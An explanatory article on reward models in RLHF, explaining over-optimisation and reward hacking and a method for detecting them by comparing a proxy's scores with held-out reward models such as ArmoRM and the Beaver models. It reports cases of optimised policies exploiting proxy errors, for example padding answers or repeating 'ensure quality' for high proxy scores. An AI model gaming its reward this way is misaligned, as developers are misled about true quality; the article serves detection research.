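# Comparing several reward models on the same responses to detect over-optimisation and reward hacking

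## What reward models are and how optimising one goes wrong

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating the response's quality. Most reward models are language models that output this number instead of predicting the next word. Developers train them on human comparisons of responses, because people find it much easier to pick the better of two responses than to write an ideal one. The reward model can then score far more responses than any team of labellers could read, and developers use those scores to improve the language model that writes the responses. Researchers call that language model the policy and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

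A reward model's score is only an estimate of quality. Optimising for a higher score partly improves the writing and partly exploits errors in the reward model. For mathematics and code, developers can often avoid this problem by using an automatic checker instead. But a checker captures a narrow notion of quality, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Helpfulness, tone and style still need a learned score.

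### Training on preference pairs

An early version of the method appears in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where labellers chose the best of four continuations of a text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 65,000 comparisons and models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labellers saw two summaries at a time, and pairs have since become the standard form of the data. Each item has a prompt x, a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂. In an example from Liu and colleagues' survey, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, and the person chose this second answer.

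To turn choices into scores, researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to maximise the probability of the choices people made, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) over the data. The loss is about 0.13 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by two points and about 2.13 for one it ranks wrongly by two points, so confident mistakes influence training most.

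The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding five to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 3 from one reward model need not mean the same as a 3 from another. Stiennon and colleagues set their zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

A reward model can be accurate overall and still have a particular weakness. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved existing summaries, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% at which a separate group of people preferred the edits. When the edit also made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model was biased towards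 longer summaries, which slightly lowers its accuracy on ordinary data, but a policy optimised against it can gain reward by writing more.

### Two ways of using the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which doesn't involve retraining the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

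Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × KL(optimised policy ‖ starting policy).

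KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over responses written by the optimised policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under that policy than under the starting one. It is zero if the policy has not changed, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. τ sets the penalty for each nat.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model saw in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the second reason, arguing that a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

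Best-of-n also moves the distribution of responses, although the policy's parameters stay fixed, and there is a simple upper bound on how far:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 256 the bound is 5.55 − 1.00, or about 4.5 nats. It grows slowly, reaching only about 10 nats at 60,000 draws per prompt. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Their counter-example is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the true divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the n draws rarely include the same one twice. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition, but prompts with one-word answers may not.

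### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effects of over-optimisation by training policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

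Measuring this effect properly would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a model, and most later experiments on the subject copy their design. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and held back a tenth of the pairs for validation. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters (6 billion in some runs) against a proxy, and at each stage scored the policy's responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

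Gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. For each method, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve of gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, with gold reward set to zero at the starting policy. Each curve can be solved for the values of d at which gold reward peaks and returns to zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
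| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back at the starting policy's level | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast real quality improves at the start, and β describes how strongly the decline sets in. For best-of-n, β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies could be optimised further before real quality declined. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the origin, where its formula has an infinite slope that the researchers consider wrong.

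Using a larger policy changed little, as the policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The comparison covers only two sizes, both small by present standards. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

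The gold score rises and then falls cleanly only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt, it can move erratically. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers generated by the smaller policy and ranked by a proxy with 12 million parameters. The top-ranked answer out of ten was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, it was a passable answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

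Reinforcement learning can produce more extreme failures. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter proxy, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. When asked for an example of a company that gives back to its community, the over-trained policy named no company. It wrote that companies should ensure compliance and transparency, and soon began repeating "ensure quality and quality and ensure quality". The proxy scored this answer at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9. Someone watching only the proxy's score would have thought training was going well, even though the answer was obviously wrong to any reader.

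### Why the proxy's own curve does not show the peak

In best-of-n sampling, the proxy's score cannot fall as n grows, because the highest of 200 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 100. Reinforcement learning is designed to raise the same score. The proxy's score should therefore rise both before and after true quality peaks.

Gao and colleagues tried to model the proxy's scores but found no satisfactory fit. At larger distances, the scores rose roughly linearly with d, even past the point where gold reward peaked, with no clear bend to mark it. Locating the peak requires the α and β of the gold curve, which come only from gold measurements.

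The KL penalty does not supply the missing information either. In Gao and colleagues' runs, gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner, so it worked like ending the run early. Gao and colleagues note that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds, a developer can use the penalty to limit the distance but still has to guess the right limit.

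Accuracy on held-out comparisons has a similar limitation. Those comparisons come from the same distribution as the reward model's training data, and optimisation moves the policy away from that distribution. Liu and colleagues stress that the reward model's error matters on the responses that optimisation selects. That error can be large even when the average error on ordinary responses is small.

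That error can do damage in two ways, only one of which makes quality fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for high scores then selects partly for noise. If noise and quality vary equally, only half of any gain in the proxy's score is real, but quality keeps rising with the score. A gap between the proxy and gold scores therefore doesn't prove that quality has fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn in quality mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will pass the point where extra length helps.

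### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

It helps to distinguish over-optimisation from reward hacking, though people often use the terms interchangeably and Gao and colleagues treat the first as a special case of the second. Over-optimisation is a measured loss of true quality after the policy has moved past the point where that quality stops rising. Reward hacking is a kind of behaviour in which the policy earns proxy reward in a way its designers would not endorse. The usual example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track.

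Over-optimisation and reward hacking can each occur without the other being visible. A policy may pad its answers to score higher on a length-biased proxy while other improvements still raise average quality. Average quality can also fall through many small errors, without any identifiable exploit.

Formal definitions of reward hacking use other criteria. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. This is strict, because over the set of all stochastic policies a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimising a policy for the proxy and ending with lower true reward than the starting policy had. On the best-of-n curve this happens only beyond d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak,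 so over-optimisation between the peak and that point would not count as hacking under this definition.

### The case for a second reward model

Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had another model scoring the same responses. A developer without a gold model can try a weaker version of this check by scoring the responses with a second reward model. A response that exploits a mistake in one reward model should not score well on another that lacks the mistake.

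Put both models on a common scale, and write the proxy's score as u + e₁ and the other model's score as u + e₂, where u is the true quality of the response and e₁ and e₂ are the two models' errors. Picking responses for a high proxy score raises u and e₁ together. If e₂ is unrelated to e₁ and u, the picking leaves e₂ alone, and the second model's score rises on average only as much as u does. In the earlier case, where half of the proxy's gain was noise, a gain of two points on the proxy would appear as one point on the second model, and one point is the true gain. (The same reasoning motivates ensembles, which combine several models into one score.)

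The argument assumes that the models make different mistakes and that the second model is competent, even on the strange responses that optimisation produces. If the models share a mistake, both scores rise and comparing them doesn't reveal it.

A toy case from Skalse and colleagues, with a second proxy added, illustrates both premises. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner, but the proxy rewards only the attic. A robot that cleans the attic and stops gets the maximum score. A second proxy that rewards only the bedroom and kitchen is also imperfect, but it gives this robot zero, so the owner learns that something is wrong. If the second proxy had also rewarded only the attic, it would have given the robot the maximum score again. If it had given every robot zero, the two proxies' scores would have differed just as much for a robot that cleaned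 the whole house, so the difference would not have helped the owner tell the two robots apart.

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the second premise holds by construction because the gold model defines what counts as good. They are less confident in the first premise, and list substantial correlation between reward models among the reasons their synthetic results might not carry over to real settings. Outside such an experiment, the second reward model is another proxy with its own errors, and a developer has to find out how far each premise holds.

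## ArmoRM, Beaver and putting their scores on one scale

A developer who wants a second reward model can download one of the many that research groups have published, such as ArmoRM or a Beaver model. These models differ in what they measure, in the size of their units and in whether a high score is good or bad, so subtracting one model's raw score from another's gives a meaningless number.

### ArmoRM

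Most reward models learn from pairs of responses, labelled with which response was better but not by how much. Many of these pairs were made from ratings. In UltraFeedback, a large public dataset, GPT-4 rated each response on several criteria, and developers later turned the ratings into pairs. A pair rated 5 and 1 then gets the same label as a pair rated 3 and 2. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which preserves this difference by learning to predict the ratings themselves.

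They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open language model Llama-3, which most of them had helped to train as a reward model on pairs in an earlier project. They gave it a new output layer and froze the rest, which they call the backbone. The backbone turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, called features. Each of the new layer's 19 outputs is a weighted sum of these features, with weights chosen to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual ratings.

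| Source of the ratings | Attributes that ArmoRM predicts |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails-30k | whether the response is safe |
| Prometheus, Argilla-Capybara, Argilla-OpenOrca | one overall rating each |

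HelpSteer's ratings run from 0 to 4 and UltraFeedback's from 1 to 10, so the researchers rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1. A safe response counted as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. They kept near-duplicates, such as the two helpfulness ratings, as separate outputs because HelpSteer's ratings came from 200 people in the United States and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4, which was given different instructions.

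To rank responses, ArmoRM needs a single number. A fixed average of the 19 ratings would be too rigid, because safety should count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when it asks for help with algebra. Wang and colleagues therefore added a gating network, a small network that reads only the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none of them negative, which add up to one. The overall score is

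R(x, y) = g₁(x) r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r′₁₉(x, y),

where gᵢ(x) is the weight of attribute i for prompt x, and r′ᵢ is its predicted rating after a correction for length. The gating network learned its weights from ten datasets of preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The correction is there because most of the 19 ratings rose with verbosity, and a mixture of them with no negative weights would have inherited the bias. Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each attribute:

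r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ × r(verbosity).

Each λᵢ in ArmoRM is chosen so that the corrected rating has zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback's responses. ArmoRM can still have a length bias on text unlike those responses, which an optimised policy may write. The correction also relies on ArmoRM's own prediction of verbosity, which may be wrong for unusual text.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The pair-trained model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. Newer models have since passed ArmoRM, but it is still popular. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, counted 42,101 downloads in the 30 days to 27 July 2026.

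### Why ArmoRM counts as one model

ArmoRM's 19 outputs resemble a panel of reward models, and *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) used them in roughly that way. It trained a 1-billion-parameter policy on mixtures of ArmoRM attributes, then tested it with 128 prompts on five attributes, three of which were not used in training. This is a reasonable way to study a change of objective, but a gain on the three unseen attributes would be weak evidence of a gain in true quality.

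ArmoRM's 19 outputs are different weighted sums of the same features. If the backbone produces identical features for a correct proof and a fluent proof with a hidden error, the two proofs get identical ratings on every attribute, including correctness and truthfulness, and no choice of weights can separate them. The gating network uses the same backbone, so it can't separate them either. Some of the labels also share a source, since GPT-4 supplied all five of UltraFeedback's ratings. The verbosity bias is a known error that affected most of the outputs.

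ArmoRM's separate ratings let a developer check whether a high score came from honesty or from code style. In a comparison of reward models, though, ArmoRM still counts as only one model.

### The Beaver reward and cost models

The Beaver models come from PKU-Alignment, a group at Peking University. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) argued that a single preference label confuses how helpful a response is with how harmful it is. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other answers fully and clearly. The full answer is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and the refusal is less harmful. A labeller who has to pick one winner must weigh helpfulness against harm privately, and different labellers will weigh them differently.

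Dai and colleagues therefore collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Labellers first marked each response as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Labellers agreed with one another 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when asked for a single overall preference.

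The helpfulness rankings train the reward model, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a separate cost model. If C is the cost and y₁ is the more harmful of two responses, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term gives the more harmful response the higher cost. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

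A high Beaver reward is good but a high Beaver cost is bad, so a developer has to reverse the sign of the cost before comparing it with another model's score. A cost of zero marks the boundary between harmless and harmful responses. Dai and colleagues relied on this boundary when they trained their policies to maximise average reward while keeping average cost below a threshold. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses from a 7-billion-parameter policy fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by labellers on prompts that included many designed to provoke harm.

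*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which proposes a rival cost model, objects that pairwise training forces the Beaver cost model to give one of two harmless responses a higher cost than the other. That is true, but the loss still allows both costs to be below zero, such as −3 and −1, in which case neither response counts as harmful. The paper's examples of harmless responses that the cost model classed as unsafe are a more serious problem, because there the classification is wrong.

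Dai and colleagues tested how well each round's Beaver models matched human labels on that round's data. They also trained a "unified" pair of models on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds.

| Accuracy on held-out labels | First round | Unified |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking by helpfulness | 78.13% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking by harm | 74.47% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 85.83% |

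The two columns use different test data, so the lower figures don't show that the unified models are worse. Most researchers download the version 1.0 models, which correspond to the first round. Labellers agreed with one another on only about two thirds of comparisons, so we shouldn't expect a reward model to come close to 100% accuracy. But the Beaver models get one pair in four wrong, which is too many for them to serve as a gold standard.

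The reward model's score also carries little information about harm. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper on the group's data, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label. Checking a suspicious response therefore requires the Beaver model that measures the quality in doubt.

A reward model can serve as a check only if the policy wasn't trained on it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) used the version 1.0 reward and cost models both to train its policies and to evaluate them.

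ArmoRM and Beaver are also not fully independent, even though different teams built them. ArmoRM learned its safety attribute from BeaverTails, and its gating network was trained on data that included part of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset used to train the Beaver models. If both models rate a response as safe, their scores may reflect the same labellers' judgement. Agreement on helpfulness is somewhat better evidence, since most of ArmoRM's helpfulness data came from other sources.

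### Why raw scores are not comparable

The most visible obstacle is the difference in scale. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, measured the gap between preferred and rejected responses on ArmoRM and on Skywork-Reward, another public model with 8 billion parameters. The average gaps were 4 to 10 points on Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 on ArmoRM. Averaging the two raw scores would in effect mean using Skywork alone.

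The difference comes from training. Under the plain Bradley-Terry loss, a score gap of 0.05 corresponds to only a 51% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so a model needs gaps of several points to give a high probability. ArmoRM's ratings run from 0 to 1, so Wang and colleagues multiplied its score by an adjustable factor inside the loss, starting at 100. With that factor, a gap of 0.05 corresponds to 99%. The factor is used only during training, so the published scores keep their small units. Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe reward scores as arbitrary up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that multiplying all of a model's scores by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change any ranking. They therefore compared accuracies across models rather than score gaps.

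The zero point raises a harder problem, because it is arbitrary for each prompt separately. Adding five to a model's scores on one prompt and subtracting eight on another leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x),

where C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response (it has nothing to do with Beaver's cost). Training compares only responses to the same prompt, so C(x) cancels from every comparison and nothing in the data determines it. Two equally good reward models can therefore differ by three points on one prompt and by minus six on the next, without disagreeing about any pair of responses.

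| Score | A higher number means | What fixes the zero point |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, single attribute | more of the attribute | the original ratings |
| ArmoRM, overall | better | nothing fixed, as the mixture changes with the prompt |
| Beaver reward | more helpful | nothing |
| Beaver cost | more harmful | the safety labels |

### Three remedies

The usual remedy is to convert each model's scores to z-scores. The developer collects a reference set of responses, for example from the starting policy, and computes the mean m and standard deviation s of each model's scores on it. A new score r then becomes

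z = (r − m) / s,

the number of standard deviations by which the response beats the reference average. The reference set has to stay fixed during optimisation. If the developer recomputed m on the latest responses at every stage, their average z-score would be zero at every stage on every model, and the very gain the comparison is meant to test would vanish.

Using a single m and s for all prompts removes differences in units but not C(x). The developer can also cancel C(x) by scoring several starting-policy responses to the same prompt and subtracting their average score, which contains C(x) too. This requires generating extra responses for every prompt, and an average of only a few responses is noisy.

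Ranking the responses to each prompt separately avoids the problem of scale, because a model's units and constants don't affect the order. But it discards the size of the differences, so a response that narrowly beats the next one looks the same as one that beats it by a large margin.

Comparisons of which response scores higher can mislead when researchers combine them across reward models. *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a way of steering language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with the Beaver models as judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. A response wins if it beats the baseline's response on both qualities, loses if it is worse on both, and ties otherwise. The preference rate is wins minus losses, as a share of all prompts. Apart from exact ties, this is just the average of the two qualities' separate rates, because a prompt on which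 the judges disagree adds one to one quality's net count and subtracts one from the other's. A high combined rate therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on both qualities, although the rule was chosen for that purpose, and the separate rates are more informative. In one comparison, helpfulness rose by 36.2 points and harmlessness fell by 5.5, yet the combined rate was +15.6.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants during training instead. They trained reward models of 220 million to 3 billion parameters and wanted to combine several by taking the median or minimum score. With free constants these are meaningless, because the model with the lowest constant on a prompt may supply the minimum for every response to it. To the usual loss they added a small penalty,

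η (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))²,

where η is a small positive number. Suppose one response should lead another by two points. The scores 11 and 9 fit the preference data as well as 1 and −1 do, but the penalty is 400η for the first pair and zero for the second. It pulls every model towards scores centred on zero for each training pair, so that independently trained models end up with similar constants.

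The penalty requires access to training, so it can't help someone who has downloaded finished models. Eisenstein and colleagues note that models trained on ratings of single responses don't need it, because the ratings already fix the level of the scores. This applies to ArmoRM's individual attribute scores but not to its overall score.

### An example with four responses

In an invented example, two reward models score the same four responses to one prompt. Model A, the proxy, has a mean score of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.03 on the reference set. Model B, which is held out, has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 5. For simplicity, neither model adds a constant specific to this prompt.

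| Response | Score on A | Score on B | z on A | z on B | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.21 | −7 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

The proxy gap is A's z-score minus B's. Raw scores would have been misleading. Response 2 is exactly average on both models, but its raw difference of 2.12 looks suspicious. B places Response 3 much closer to average than A does, although the raw difference of −0.32 suggests that B rated it higher.

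Best-of-4 sampling with A would return response 4, which B ranks last. Reward hacking produces this pattern, but so would an excellent response that B scored too low. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two cases, so someone has to read the response.

Three statistics summarise how far two models agree on an ordering. Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs that both models put in the same order. Four responses make six pairs, and A and B agree on only two of them: response 1 beats response 2, and response 3 beats response 2. Their agreement is therefore 2/6, or 33%. Two unrelated models would agree on half the pairs on average.

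Kendall's correlation, written τ, puts the same count on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here gives (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. A variant called τ-b adjusts the denominator when a model gives some responses equal scores.

Spearman's correlation, written ρ, uses the distance between the ranks. With n responses and no ties,

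ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)).

With 1 as the lowest rank, A ranks the four responses 2, 1, 3 and 4, and B ranks them 4, 2, 3 and 1. The squared differences are 4, 1, 0 and 9, which sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. Response 4 contributes 9 of the 14 because squaring the differences gives one large reversal more weight than several small ones.

Four responses are too few for a ρ of −0.4 to be strong evidence of disagreement. If B ordered them at random, ρ would be −0.4 or lower in 9 of the 24 possible orderings, or 37.5% of the time. Rank correlations on single prompts are informative only when averaged over many prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues, for example, drew five responses to each prompt in a validation set and averaged Spearman's ρ over pairs of reward models.

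### Agreement across prompts and within a prompt

Pooling all the responses and computing one correlation usually gives a higher figure than averaging ρ over prompts. Suppose one model scores two responses to an easy prompt 5 and 6, and two responses to a hard prompt 1 and 2. A second model scores the same responses 6 and 5, and 2 and 1. The models disagree about which response is better on both prompts, yet the Pearson correlation of the four pooled pairs of scores is 0.88, because both models give higher scores on the easy prompt.

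The same problem appears in milder form in real data. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference quality labels. The pooled correlation was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 when each prompt's average was subtracted from both sets of scores. Choosing the response GPT-5 scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have given over a random choice. That response was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, against 25% by chance.

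Landesberg's breakdown of the variance explains the difference. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the labels. The pooled correlation is a weighted sum of the correlation between prompt averages and the correlation within prompts, and the within-prompt correlation has a weight of √(0.26 × 0.19), or 0.22. Agreement about which response to a prompt is better therefore contributed about 0.06 of the pooled correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had been unable to tell the responses to a prompt apart, the pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41.

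GPT-5 served here as a judge. It was prompted to give a score from 0 to 100 and had no special training as a reward model. Some of its weakness comes from that format. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs within a prompt were tied. It agreed with the labels on 67.6% of the untied pairs, but on only 55.2% of all pairs if each tie counts as half. Trained reward models output finely graded numbers and rarely tie. The effect of prompt averages doesn't depend on the format, however, and applies to any two scorers that both give higher scores on prompts that are easier to answer well.

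Training a reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt leaves a constant in its scores undetermined for each prompt. If two models' constants are unrelated, they add noise to the correlation pooled across prompts and can make it too low. The pooled correlation can therefore be too high or too low. Optimisation chooses among responses to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one to report.

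The same breakdown affects z-scores. If differences between prompts make up 74% of a model's variance, the typical spread among responses to one prompt is √0.26, or about half, of the overall standard deviation. Dividing by the overall figure makes differences within a prompt about half as large as dividing by the within-prompt figure would. For a second model with a different breakdown, the differences would shrink by a different factor, and the comparison would show a proxy gap that reflects only the choice of s. A developer comparing responses to the same prompt should use the standard deviation within prompts.

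### Faults in the scoring itself

All of this assumes that a reward model always gives the same response the same score. In practice, the score also depends on the software around the model. It varies with the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. It also varies with the batch size, the number of responses the software processes together, even though this should make no difference.

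A user of RewardBench's command-line tool noticed that the Beaver cost model's agreement with UltraFeedback's preferences was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from the newsletter Interconnects, describes the investigation that followed, which used 985 prompts. The maintainers stopped the software from cutting off the ends of long inputs and changed where it added padding. With these changes and the correct template, agreement stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% for batch sizes from one to 20.

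The template had a much larger effect on the scores themselves. Correcting it raised the average score of the preferred responses from 2.68 to 3.61, an increase of a quarter of the scores' standard deviation. Changing the batch size moved that average by at most about 0.01. Agreement with the preference labels changed by only one or two percentage points, because the template shifted the scores of preferred and rejected responses together. An accuracy test would therefore barely detect the fault, but the whole shift would appear in a proxy gap if the developer had scored the reference set with one template and the new responses with another.

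Small changes could flip some pairs because the cost model hardly separated preferred responses from rejected ones. Their average scores differed by 0.16, against a standard deviation of about 3.5. This is unsurprising because the model measures harm, while the dataset is about general quality.

The meaning of the 45% agreement also depends on whether the tool reversed the sign of the cost. If it used the raw cost, the model rated the preferred response as less harmful in about 55% of pairs. If it reversed the sign, the model did so in 45% of pairs. The positive averages suggest that the tool reversed the sign, since a raw cost of 3.6 would class the typical UltraFeedback answer as harmful.

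Other public reward models had worse faults. One model, built on an older language model called DeBERTa, gave five copies of the same text in one batch scores ranging from −1.98 to −2.74. In another case, the software cut off the end-of-text marker, where the model produces its score. Interconnects concludes that errors of 1 to 3% in accuracy are unavoidable with current tools.

A developer can easily check for these faults by scoring the same few hundred responses twice, at different batch sizes and in a different order, and measuring how much the z-scores change. Proxy gaps no larger than that change may come from the software, so the developer should set them aside before looking for reward hacking in the rest.

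## Testing whether a gain on one reward model carries over to others

A developer can test a gain on the proxy by tracking other reward models' scores over the same optimisation steps. This is the procedure Gao and colleagues used in their experiment, except that ordinary reward models, which have errors of their own, replace the gold model.

### The steps of the test

The developer sets aside a few hundred prompts that were not used to train the policy or the proxy. During reinforcement learning, the developer saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and has each checkpoint answer all of these prompts. The proxy and the held-out reward models then score every response.

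The developer plots each reward model's average z-score against training steps or the KL divergence. The starting policy's answers are the reference set for the z-scores, so every curve begins at zero. While the curves rise together, the gain is carrying over. If the held-out models' curves flatten or fall while the proxy's keeps rising, the later gains are specific to the proxy.

For best-of-n, one large batch of responses is enough. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave them exact averages for every n up to 256 without further sampling. The calculation is short. Sort the N responses to a prompt by proxy score, and draw n of them at random. The response in position i, counting from the lowest, is the winner if the draw includes it and the other n − 1 all come from the i − 1 responses below it. The probability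 of this is

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each response's held-out score by this probability gives the expected held-out score of the best of n.

The invented example with four responses from the previous section shows the result. Model A is the proxy and model B is held out.

| n | Average z on A | Average z on B |
|---|---|---|
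| 1 | 1.50 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.33 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 2.75 | −0.63 |
| 4 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

On this prompt, none of the proxy's gain carries over. A real test would average these curves over all the prompts.

Finally, the developer computes the rank correlation between the two reward models' scores within each prompt, using several responses per prompt at each checkpoint. This shows whether the models still rank the policy's current responses similarly, while the curves show whether its average score has risen on both models. The correlation can fall before the curves separate.

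### Separate data and separate pretraining

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early version of this test, done at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues split their preference data into two parts with no shared comparisons and trained a reward model on each. They optimised the policy against one model and used the other to measure the results. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, both scores rose, so some of the gain carried over to the second model, but the scores diverged as the policy moved further from its starting point.

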